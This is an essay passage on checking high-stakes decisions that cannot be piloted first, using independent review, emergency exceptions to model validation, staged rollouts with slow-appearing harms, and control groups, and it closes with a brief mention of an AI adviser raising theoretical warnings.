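Some decisions cannot be tested on a small scale first. The American military could not run a pilot of boarding a Chinese ship, but a second look at the underlying intelligence worked. The physicists who feared igniting the atmosphere likewise had to rely on checking their calculation. For such decisions, independent review has to find the errors that a trial would otherwise reveal, without any results to examine.

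Emergencies weaken the protection that validation offers. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that an "urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before validating it. In that case, it recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is reasonable, but the people who want to use a model often decide what is urgent. Mao's government treated the whole Great Leap Forward as urgent. An emergency exception is safer if it expires automatically and only someone other than the planner can renew it.

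Staged deployment can fail completely when harms take decades to appear. Suppose the farming plan that spread from one county to 1,000 in four years ruins the soil, but the damage takes twenty years to become visible. By the time it is visible in the first county, 900 others will have followed the plan for 17 years. Expanding slowly enough to prevent this would also delay every good plan by decades.

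A government can keep some counties on the old plan as a lasting comparison. This would make damage from the new plan easier to recognise, but would not reveal it any sooner. Theory can sometimes provide an earlier warning, as it did when chemists predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. An AI adviser might find more dangers this way, but planners would have to act on its warning before anyone could measure the harm.
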